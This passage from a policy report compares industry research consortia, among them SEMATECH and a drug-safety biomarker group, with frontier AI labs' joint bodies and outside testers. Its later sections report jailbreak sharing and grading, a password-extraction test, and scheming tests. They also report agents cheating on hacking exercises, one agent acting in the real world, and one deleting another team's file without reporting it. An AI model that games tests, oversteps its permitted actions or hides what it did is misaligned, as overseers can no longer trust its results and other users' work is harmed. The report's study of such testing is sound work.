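The dues favoured large companies. A firm with sales of 20 million dollars would have paid 5 per cent of its sales to meet the minimum, while one with sales of 3 billion would have paid half a per cent. Newcomers also owed dues for every year since the founding, a rule meant to stop companies from waiting to join until SEMATECH had succeeded. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said that they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Foreign-owned companies could not join. Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi's American subsidiary as one that SEMATECH turned away in 1988, and Flamm and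 Wang name NEC.

Outsiders objected most to a rule that barred suppliers, for one year, from selling non-members any machine they had developed with SEMATECH's help. Equipment makers also disliked the rule, since they needed customers worldwide to survive. SEMATECH dropped it in 1991 and kept only the members' right to order first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

This created the opposite problem, because a company that could buy the same machine slightly later had less reason to pay dues. But outsiders do not seem to have gained much by 1992. GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member manufacturers, who generally reported slight benefits at most, though five thought SEMATECH was at least moderately improving the American industry's position. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership.

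Members gave mixed assessments of SEMATECH's returns. Of the 13 that responded to GAO, six said they were at least breaking even, and two more had done so for the first time in 1991. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million. Harris and LSI Logic said they had not received the returns they expected.

Congress had never set criteria for ending the grant. In 1992 the Pentagon's research agency wanted to phase it out, while SEMATECH said it could not meet its goals on less than $200 million a year. Ten of the twelve remaining members were unwilling to pay more. Two years later SEMATECH announced it would give up the subsidy, and federal funding ended in fiscal year 1996. Members then contributed more of their own money. SEMATECH also opened up to foreign chip makers, and five of its 13 corporate members were foreign when Flamm and Wang wrote.

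Companies that could leave SEMATECH at two years' notice chose to pay its full cost. That is better evidence of its value than any of the regressions, but it doesn't show that the public money was unnecessary. The Pentagon agency considered the grant critical in 1987, when many experts doubted that these rivals could cooperate.

### Seven markers of kidney damage

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium had a narrower purpose. Organ damage ends the development of at least a third of drug candidates, and every company wants to detect it early. A press release from Nature Biotechnology lists seventeen drug companies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency and several non-profit institutions as participants.

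The usual tests for kidney damage measure creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Kidneys have a lot of spare capacity, so both levels can stay normal until the damage is extensive. Researchers at Merck and Novartis looked instead for proteins in urine that change when kidney tissue is injured. Technology Networks reports that they tested these biomarkers and shared their findings with the other consortium members for further study. The consortium then submitted one application to both regulators and met jointly with their scientists.

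Rats are useful for checking such a marker because a pathologist can later examine the kidney under a microscope for damage. Suppose 100 rats have kidney damage and 100 do not, and researchers set the alarm level of each test so that it wrongly flags five healthy rats. If creatinine then detects 50 of the rats with damage and the new marker detects 80, the new marker is better at that rate of false alarms. Repeating this for every possible alarm level gives a curve for each test. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen rat with kidney damage has a higher reading than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

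The seven markers were KIM-1, albumin, total protein, β2-microglobulin, cystatin C, clusterin and trefoil factor 3. The Critical Path Institute (2010), the non-profit that runs the consortium, announced ten papers on the evaluation. In one of them, Novartis researchers tested four of the markers in ten animal studies. Clusterin was better than both blood tests at detecting damage to the kidney's tubules, and total protein, cystatin C and β2-microglobulin were better than the blood tests at detecting damage to its filters. No single marker was best for every kind of injury, which is one reason to submit several together.

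The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) record that its committee adopted the conclusions in April 2008, consulted on them until July and finalised them in January 2009. *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), from the same month, sets out the FDA's assessment. Both regulators accepted the markers, but only for limited use. Because the evidence came from rats, the FDA's letter to the consortium refers to drug-induced kidney damage in rats.

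The regulators had taken part in the consortium whose evidence they judged, as TÜV Rheinland did in safe.trAIn. That may have given them a reason to be generous, but it also let the companies find out, before they applied, what evidence they needed.

### Qualification for a context of use

Qualification means that a regulator accepts a method for a stated purpose, its "context of use". Without it, a company that relies on a new kidney marker has to defend the marker for each drug. If seventeen companies each used the marker for five drugs, they would have to make the case 85 times, and different reviewers might reach different conclusions. Federico Goodsaid, an FDA reviewer, said in Pink Sheet's *Moving Biomarkers To General Acceptance* that all the agency's clinical divisions would accept a qualified marker.

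Under the FDA's current programme, applicants submit a letter of intent, then a plan for collecting the evidence, and finally the full evidence. *Extracellular RNAs as potential biomarkers for cancer* notes that companies can afterwards use the marker in many drug programmes without another FDA review of it. This includes companies that did not belong to the consortium that did the work.

The context of use is rather like an operational design domain for a test. A marker qualified for rats may fail in people, so a company needs new evidence or a separate agreement with the regulator to use it in people. Qualification also covers only the method, so the company still has to run the test properly and show that its drug is safe.

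No authority has qualified the methods from KI Absicherung in this way, so each carmaker still has to persuade its assessor separately. Drug regulators had the advantage that rat kidneys change little from year to year. AI assessors lack that advantage, because a test that works on one generation of neural networks may not work on the next.

### What regulators have qualified since

| Year | Step for kidney markers |
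|---|---|
| 2004 | The two regulators create the framework for reviewing voluntary data submissions |
| 2008 | They accept seven markers for animal studies |
| 2010 | They accept further markers from the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), another consortium |
| 2016 | NGAL, another protein, joins the list for animal studies |
| 2018 | The FDA qualifies a panel of six markers for early trials in healthy volunteers |

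According to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*, the 2018 panel combines clusterin, cystatin C and KIM-1, all from the original seven, with NAG, NGAL and osteopontin. The first decision, on use in rats, came four years after the framework, and the decision on use in healthy volunteers came ten years after that. Trials in patients, who may already have damaged kidneys, were still only hoped for. *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis* reports that a different body, the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, assembled the team behind the panel.

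Few other markers have got this far in Europe. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 European procedures on biomarkers between 2008 and 2020, of which nine ended in a qualification opinion. The other 68 include requests for the regulator's advice on markers still in development, so they were not all failures. Three of the nine opinions concerned trials of one Alzheimer's drug from Bristol-Myers Squibb. A company has good reason to pay for evidence it needs for trials of its own drug, but less reason to pay for a general method that its rivals can use.

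After a method is qualified, people still have to use it. HESI's own account, *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, describes its kidney markers as routine across the drug industry. It also traces part of an international guideline to a HESI project that tested how well laboratory methods predict the risk that a drug will disturb the heart's rhythm in people. The project's published results supplied supporting data for the guideline. HESI has an interest in claiming this influence, but the link from published experiments to a named guideline is more specific than any evidence of influence from the German car projects.

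A regulator's backing can also turn out to be wrong. In 2016 the European agency issued a letter of support, a weaker endorsement than qualification, for experimental markers of liver damage from drugs. It withdrew the letter in April 2019 after misconduct at one of the research centres involved, as *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol* reports. Because the markers were experimental, few drug decisions can have depended on them. The same misconduct behind a qualified marker would be more serious, since every company using the marker would have to re-examine its results at once.

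## Joint bodies that frontier AI labs already have

SEMATECH and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium each gave a group of rivals one contract and a fairly specific task. Frontier labs have several looser arrangements. Six companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. NIST, the American standards agency, set up a much larger consortium that also includes labs, and some labs help develop AILuminate, a safety benchmark. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and tested each other's models.

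### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. By comparison, KI Absicherung's budget averaged almost 14 million euros a year. The report doesn't give the number of staff, but if an employee costs $200,000 a year, the whole 2025 revenue would pay for 15 people. Administration accounted for 35 per cent of spending that year.

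To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. Neither xAI, which develops Grok, nor any Chinese company is on the 2025 list of members. Most of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, which suits an organisation that mainly writes about safety practices and does few experiments.

The Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, all publicly available, according to its *Publications*. The technical reports mostly describe what members already do. For example, the Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that members use or are researching against three dangers, and the known limits of those controls. The dangers are help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves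 without human direction.

Several reports deal with "frontier AI frameworks", in which a lab states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it would do about them. The lab sets a threshold for each main risk, tests its models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by February 2026 every Forum member had published a framework that covers cyber threats.

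The Forum says it played a key role in pioneering these frameworks, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, more than a year before the Forum's first brief on what a framework should contain. Companies also promised governments such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Forum has probably made the frameworks more alike, which makes them easier to compare.

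### Sharing and grading jailbreaks

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats, such as the methods of people who try to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks or at developing biological weapons.

The exchange is confidential, and the agreement covers only the member companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models more secure. Outsiders cannot check this claim because they do not see the information. Still, learning about a jailbreak found at one lab plausibly helps another, since the same jailbreak often works on several models.

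The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority that something has gone wrong. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a single mechanism for both may be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. An engineer who has just found a new jailbreak wants to warn colleagues at other labs within hours and may have incomplete information, while a regulator needs a full account for which the company is answerable.

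A shared collection of jailbreaks soon becomes too long to be useful unless members can tell which entries are urgent. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a severity scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock, how wide their scope is, and how easily people can use them. Earlier, when Anthropic re-released its model Claude Fable 5, it published an early draft of a similar scale, written with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme.

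An invented example shows what such a scale has to settle. Suppose engineers score two jailbreaks from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

| | Ability unlocked | Scope | Ease of use | Sum | Product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Jailbreak B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

B is worse if the engineers add or multiply the scores, but A is worse if they use only the highest one. Two labs could therefore agree on all six scores and still fix the two problems in a different order. A single rule for combining scores would be useful, even if it is partly arbitrary. The obvious test is to have several labs grade the same jailbreaks separately and see how often they agree. The scale is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether members will use it to decide what to fix first, though Anthropic's draft suggests that at least one of them wants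 to.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, created the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It has about $12 million. The first round of grants gave 12 recipients $4 million, and the second, in November 2025, gave 11 recipients more than $5.2 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

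The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. For example, a test-taker might see a cell culture that has gone wrong and have to identify the most likely cause. This matters because people usually learn troubleshooting in the lab and cannot easily look it up.

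SecureBio and its co-authors tried the questions on virologists first, who answered about 22 per cent correctly in their own specialities with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent when the test came out in April 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used SecureBio's virology questions to assess new models before release, and this use is the best evidence that money from the labs' joint body has changed what labs do. A high score doesn't show that a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help, so labs need other tests as well.

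SecureBio shares the questions with safety teams, regulators and academic researchers but keeps them off the open internet so that they don't end up in training data. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025 it had not yet released them because reviewers were still checking whether the prompts would give away dangerous information, a problem KI Absicherung did not have with its pedestrian images.

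### The NIST consortium

NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including the large labs, universities and public-interest groups. The Forum was a founding member. Members signed cooperative research agreements, which allow an American federal laboratory to contribute staff and equipment but not to pay its partners. The consortium had far more members than KI Absicherung, but without grants it had no comparable budget for shared data or a common test object.

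Its results are hard to separate from those of the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that ran it. A typical example is the institute's draft guideline on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, from July 2024. It asks developers to:

1. anticipate how people might misuse a model
2. plan how to manage that risk
3. protect the model from theft
4. measure the risk
5. make sure the risk is under control before release
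6. watch for misuse afterwards
7. publish suitable information about all this.

Members and outsiders could comment, and the Forum did so that September. The institute published a second draft in January 2025. A guideline like this has no test score, but a consortium could usefully check whether two assessors who apply it to the same model reach the same verdict. The large labs were already doing much of what the draft recommends, so it is hard to credit it with changing practice.

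In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus mainly on national security risks and voluntary agreements with companies. It is unclear how much joint work the consortium has done since. The Forum's dealings with NIST have looked more like ordinary consultation. It commented on a planned testing standard in September 2025 and on the security of AI agents in March 2026, and it presented its views on information sharing at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

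### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of dues-paying members, best known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests on which chip makers compete. Engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm worked with academics on its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction.

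The first version works like this:

1. People write about 24,000 prompts that might draw out a harmful answer.
2. MLCommons sets half aside as practice material for developers and keeps the other half secret, so that nobody can train a model on the official test.
3. The chatbot answers each secret prompt once, with no follow-up questions.
4. Several AI models trained as graders decide whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written rules.
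5. MLCommons calculates the share of violations and compares it with that of a reference system, which it built from small, freely available models.

The last step determines the grade. If the reference system broke the rules in 4 per cent of its answers (an invented figure), the grades would be as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Share of violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 per cent | Below 0.1 per cent |
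| Very good | Less than half the reference | 0.1 to 2 per cent |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 2 to 6 per cent |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 6 to 12 per cent |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | Above 12 per cent |

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o was "good", and no system was "excellent".

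The top grade can only be measured reliably if the graders make very few errors. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 12 of 12,000 answers, or 0.1 per cent. If the graders wrongly flag 1 per cent of the harmless answers, they add about 120 false violations, and the measured rate rises to 1.1 per cent. At that error rate, the benchmark can reliably separate poor systems from good ones, but it can't reliably show which of the good ones are excellent.

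Single questions are also an easy test, because people who want harmful help keep trying. MLCommons has therefore added a jailbreak benchmark, now at version 0.5. It applies known attack techniques, scores the answers by the same rules, and reports the "resilience gap", the difference between a system's normal safety score and its score under attack. A chatbot that normally answers safely 95 per cent of the time, but only 75 per cent under attack, has a gap of 20 percentage points. As in KI Absicherung's brittleness tests, a small gap is reassuring only if the normal score is high.

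AILuminate is closer to the German projects than any of the Forum's work is, because members built the benchmark together and any developer can have a system graded. It seems to have little influence on frontier labs, which rarely mention its grades when they release a model. There is no well-known case of a lab changing a model because of a grade. The benchmark probably matters more to companies that buy chatbots and want a simple comparison.

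### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results on 27 August.

Each company switched off some of the filters around its models because they would have blocked many of the test prompts. Access was otherwise limited. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, so it could send prompts and read the answers, including Claude's written reasoning, but could not see how Anthropic had trained the models (OpenAI, 2025). Valeo had more access when it tested Bosch's autoencoder, because it received the code and could retrain the network.

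OpenAI's tests fell into four groups.

| Group | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model put the developer's instructions above the user's? | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Do the model's trained safeguards hold? | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does the model invent facts? | Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more errors |
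| Scheming | Does the model deceive people in pursuit of a goal? | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

One of the instruction tests hides a password in the developer's instructions and then tries many ways to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on the easier version. OpenAI found that on one prompt, Opus 4 recognised the attack in its reasoning and concluded that it should answer with nothing, but revealed the password by quoting it, along with the attacker's text, while explaining this.

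The hallucination results show why a single score can mislead. Suppose that, on 100 difficult questions, one model refuses 70, gets 12 right and 18 wrong, while another refuses 10, gets 45 right and 45 wrong. (These figures are invented, apart from the 70.) A doctor would probably prefer the first model because it makes far fewer errors, while someone looking for ideas would probably prefer the second because it gives nearly four times as many correct answers.

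OpenAI rightly warns against exact comparisons. Its testers found some of the hostile conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. This gave Claude an advantage, because an attack tailored to one model often works less well on another. Automatic graders also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for these mistakes.

Anthropic's tests put models in simulated, high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic finds it especially useful to compare notes on such tests because no single team can try every way of designing a scenario. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that OpenAI's other three models often caused more concern than either Claude model. Both companies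 published findings that favoured a competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than most of what labs publish about themselves.

It is less clear that the exercise changed anything. OpenAI writes that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing priorities, and points to improvements in GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in early August, only weeks after the tests, so most of that work must have been under way already. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common software would make the next round easier still. A consortium would be well suited to building that software. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and neither appears to have published a second round by December 2026.

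### Tests by outsiders

Government institutes and private testing companies examine the same models but are not competitors. Their recent work on cheating is a good comparison because cheating distorts every lab's test results.

CAISI reads transcripts to find out how a model solved a task, since a model that looks up the answer can still be scored as successful. NIST reports that in a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 found the answer online in three cases and o3 in one, while at least nine other models, including Claude Opus 4, never did. In a programming benchmark based on real software bugs, an agent can cheat by looking up a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed.

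All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that Britain's AI Security Institute examined tried to get around the rules of its hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* described an incident at the institute in which an agent took action in the real world. The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet, and its researchers did not yet know whether the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

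Both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar break-outs from their own tests in the preceding month. Every lab and institute therefore needs safe test environments, and nobody sells them as a product, so they are a good candidate for precompetitive research. In the same month the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models. Participation is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

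Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company keeps the test items private, as MLCommons does, and collects new attacks through public competitions, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes.

Its cheating benchmark gives an agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent takes an illegitimate shortcut. In one scenario, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

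| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences mean little. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and its upper end nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

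The tracker also measures how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards against biological misuse. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 2.9 per cent. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 77 per cent chance (1 − 0.971⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts by one person resemble each other, so the true chance may be lower, but a low rate per attempt is not enough protection against someone who keeps trying.

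Outside testing improves on the labs' joint bodies by covering companies that have not joined them, such as xAI, and by naming the worst performers. The Forum has little reason to publish such a comparison, since Google helped found it and one of Google's models has the highest cheating rate in the table. Gray Swan, however, can observe only a model's behaviour. It can show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most runs, but Google's engineers are much better placed to find out which part of the training caused this.

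Gray Swan is also not entirely independent. Faisal reports that it funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Anyone may reuse its published data, which at least makes the rankings easier to check.

### Research, exchange and self-regulation

Few of the labs' arrangements are joint research, in which each partner does part of the work.

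| Arrangement | What the labs do together | Who may use the results | Joint research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's briefs and reports | Describe and compare their practices | Everybody | No, mostly statements of good practice |
| Forum's information sharing | Exchange jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members | No, an exchange |
| AI Safety Fund | Pay outside researchers | Depends on the grant; approved users for the virology test | No, the grantees do the research |
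| NIST consortium | Advise on guidelines | Everybody | In its contracts, but little in practice |
| AILuminate | Develop a benchmark with academics and chip makers | Any developer, except for the secret prompts | Yes |
| Cross-tests of 2025 | Test each other's models | Everybody can read the findings | Yes, but only two labs and apparently one round |

Exchanging jailbreaks may well prevent more harm than a benchmark does, so the classification should not count against it. But an exchange passes on what each lab already knows. It doesn't provide time or money for new research, such as testing whether a monitor that works on Claude would also work on Gemini.

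The main new body planned in 2026 will not fill this gap either. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Researchers have also proposed a publicly funded consortium of labs, but no government has set one up.

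The three companies modelled the new body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The labs had wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. It is not yet known how the new body would enforce its rules, and a lab that disliked a standard could presumably leave.

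The authority would also need good tests before it could require them. ISO's committee on AI in road vehicles could draw on engineers who had spent three years trying out methods on a shared pedestrian detector. The frontier labs have no shared system like that, so the authority's first standards will probably be based on the labs' own tests, the Forum's reports and whatever outsiders such as Gray Swan have published.

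## What the consortia shared, what they withheld and why

The table compares the cases. The time given for each case runs from the start of the project, unless stated otherwise, to the first standard, ruling or documented use by outsiders, even if nobody has shown that the project caused it.

| Case | Public share of costs | Members | Test object | Open outputs | Route to a standard or regulator | Time taken |
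|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KI Absicherung | 47% | Rival carmakers and suppliers, research institutes | Pedestrian detectors | Papers, partners' final reports | ISO/PAS 8800 | 65 months |
| PEGASUS and VVM | Part | Carmakers, suppliers, research institutes | Whole automated cars in traffic scenarios | Test and development methods | ISO 34502, ISO/TS 5083, ASAM | About 6 years |
| safe.trAIn | Part | One train maker, rival testing companies, research institutes | Obstacle detection for a regional train | Method for safety concerns, two specifications | DIN and DKE; trial assessments | 39 months (whole project) |
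| Safe AI Engineering | 50% | Rival carmakers and suppliers, a testing company, a federal institute | Pedestrian detector | None so far | Planned | Running for 21 months |
| Confiance.ai | Two thirds | Companies from different industries | About a dozen problems of the members' own | Method, guidelines, software | European committees | No standard named after 5 years |
| DEEL | Unclear | Mainly aerospace companies and researchers | No single one | White paper, six software libraries | ED-324 / ARP6983 | Still a draft after 8 years |
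| AVSI | No government programme | Rival aircraft companies, NASA, FAA | None | Report | ED-324 / ARP6983 | Still a draft 6 years after the report |
| SEMATECH | Just under half until 1996 | Rival chip makers | Production machines | Cost model, available to suppliers | Members required it of suppliers | About 5 years |
| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | Unclear | Rival drug companies, regulators | Rats with kidney damage | Papers, seven markers | FDA and European Medicines Agency | 4 years from the regulators' framework |
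| Frontier Model Forum | None | Six rival labs | None | Briefs and reports | Comments to NIST | No standard after 3 years |
| NIST consortium | Staff, but no grants | More than 200 organisations | None | Draft guidelines | NIST itself | 5 months to a first draft |
| AILuminate | None; members pay dues | AI companies, chip makers, academics | Chatbots | Grades, practice prompts | None so far | None so far |
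| Anthropic and OpenAI cross-tests | None | Two rival labs | Each other's models | Findings | None | None so far |

Members mostly shared ways of examining a system, such as definitions, test procedures and argument patterns. They withheld the systems they sell and the data behind them. KI Absicherung's partners did exchange trained networks and images, but they had made these for the project and nobody planned to sell them.

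Organizations also keep material secret for reasons other than competition. Publishing MLCommons's secret prompts or SecureBio's virology questions would spoil them as tests, and some of Nemesys Insights' prompts might help an attacker.

A larger public share did not bring faster results. SEMATECH and the drug consortium probably benefited more from having users waiting for what they produced. But a regulator's presence is not enough, since AVSI had the FAA as a member from the start and the aviation standard is still a draft.

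### When rivals do more research together

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, explain when joint research makes sense for two competing firms. Each firm first decides how much research to do, then how much to sell. Research lowers a firm's own production cost, and a share β of the benefit reaches the rival without payment. This share is the spillover. If the firms do research *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first firm's cost per unit is

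*A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂,

where *A* is the cost without any research. If β is 0.8, research that saves the first firm one euro per unit saves its rival 80 cents.

An amount *x* of research costs γ*x*²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The market price is *a* minus *b* times total sales. Once the research is done, competition leads the first firm to sell

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*.

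The term with *x*₂ is the effect of the rival's research on the first firm. This research lowers the first firm's costs, but it also lowers the rival's, which makes the rival a tougher competitor. If β is below one half, 2β − 1 is negative and the harm to the first firm outweighs the benefit. If β is above one half, the first firm gains overall.

A firm that decides alone ignores its effect on the other and counts only 2 − β. Two firms that want to maximise their combined profit add the effect on the rival, which gives (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β. Each firm then does research up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it earns:

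- separately: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)(1 + β)]

The second formula has 1 + β where the first has 2 − β, and is otherwise the same. A larger value there means more research, so joint research exceeds separate research if 1 + β > 2 − β, that is, if β > ½.

With a market margin *a* − *A* of 10 and a cost parameter *b*γ of 2, the results are:

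| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research per firm, separately | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Research per firm, jointly | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Fall in unit cost, separately | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Fall in unit cost, jointly | 5.6 | 1.9 |

When little of each firm's research spills over to the other, each does research partly to take sales from the other. Firms that decide together how much research to do stop doing this, so they do less research and customers pay more.

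The model also shows why competition authorities care whether cooperation extends beyond research. With β = 0.8 and *b* = 1, the two firms sell 10.4 units in total if they cooperate only on research. If they also agree on how much to sell, they do more research (3.8 each) but sell only 8.4 units, fewer than the 8.8 they would sell without cooperating.

### Why firms keep their networks

Nobody has measured the spillover parameter β for assurance methods, but it is probably high for argument patterns and test procedures. An engineer can copy an argument pattern after reading it once. Methods can also spread through suppliers that work for several carmakers and through assessors, who have to see each company's method. In an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect more spillovers from generic, precompetitive research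 than from the development of a specific product, because the results of generic research are harder for a company to keep to itself.

Training data and product networks are easier to protect. A carmaker can keep its recordings on its own servers, and a network trained for one camera and one car is less useful with others. β is probably well below one half for both, so under the model rivals have little to gain from deciding on them jointly.

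This explanation is incomplete, because "joint" in the 1988 model means only that the firms agree on how much research to do. Members of a consortium also exchange results, which raises β. According to the 1990 erratum, β can reach 1 if the firms communicate perfectly, for instance in a shared laboratory. With the same figures as before, each firm would then do 4 units of research, and unit costs would fall by 8. Taken literally, the model implies that two identical firms should pool everything, including their networks.

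Real firms are not identical. Suppose one already has a network that lowers its unit cost by 3, its rival has nothing comparable, and neither does further research. With *b* = 1, the owner earns 28.4 and the rival 5.4 if the owner keeps the network secret. If the owner gives it away, each earns 18.8, so the owner loses about a third of its profit. The rival gains more than the owner loses, so it could afford a licence fee that covers the loss. The German ministry's principle that partners pay market prices for use outside the project fits this case well.

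Firms can also do joint and private research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two competing firms that do both. In the model, joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total, and its share rises with spillovers. The two kinds of research reinforce each other, because what a firm learns in the consortium also makes its private research more productive.

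### Accidents and regulators

The model treats research as a way to cut costs, so it omits two reasons to share that are specific to safety.

One reason to share a test method is that a serious accident can harm the whole industry. Suppose an accident costs the responsible carmaker 100 million euros and each of three rivals 40 million, through lost sales and stricter rules. A carmaker that uses a method that lowers its chance of such an accident by one percentage point saves an expected 1 million euros on its own accidents. If it also gives the method to its three rivals, their accidents become less likely too, which saves it another 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 million, more than it saves by using the method itself.

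The figures are invented, and the effect could be the opposite. If customers blame the accident on one brand, they may switch to a competitor, which then has less reason to help that brand avoid accidents. The argument is strongest while the public sees automated cars as a single technology.

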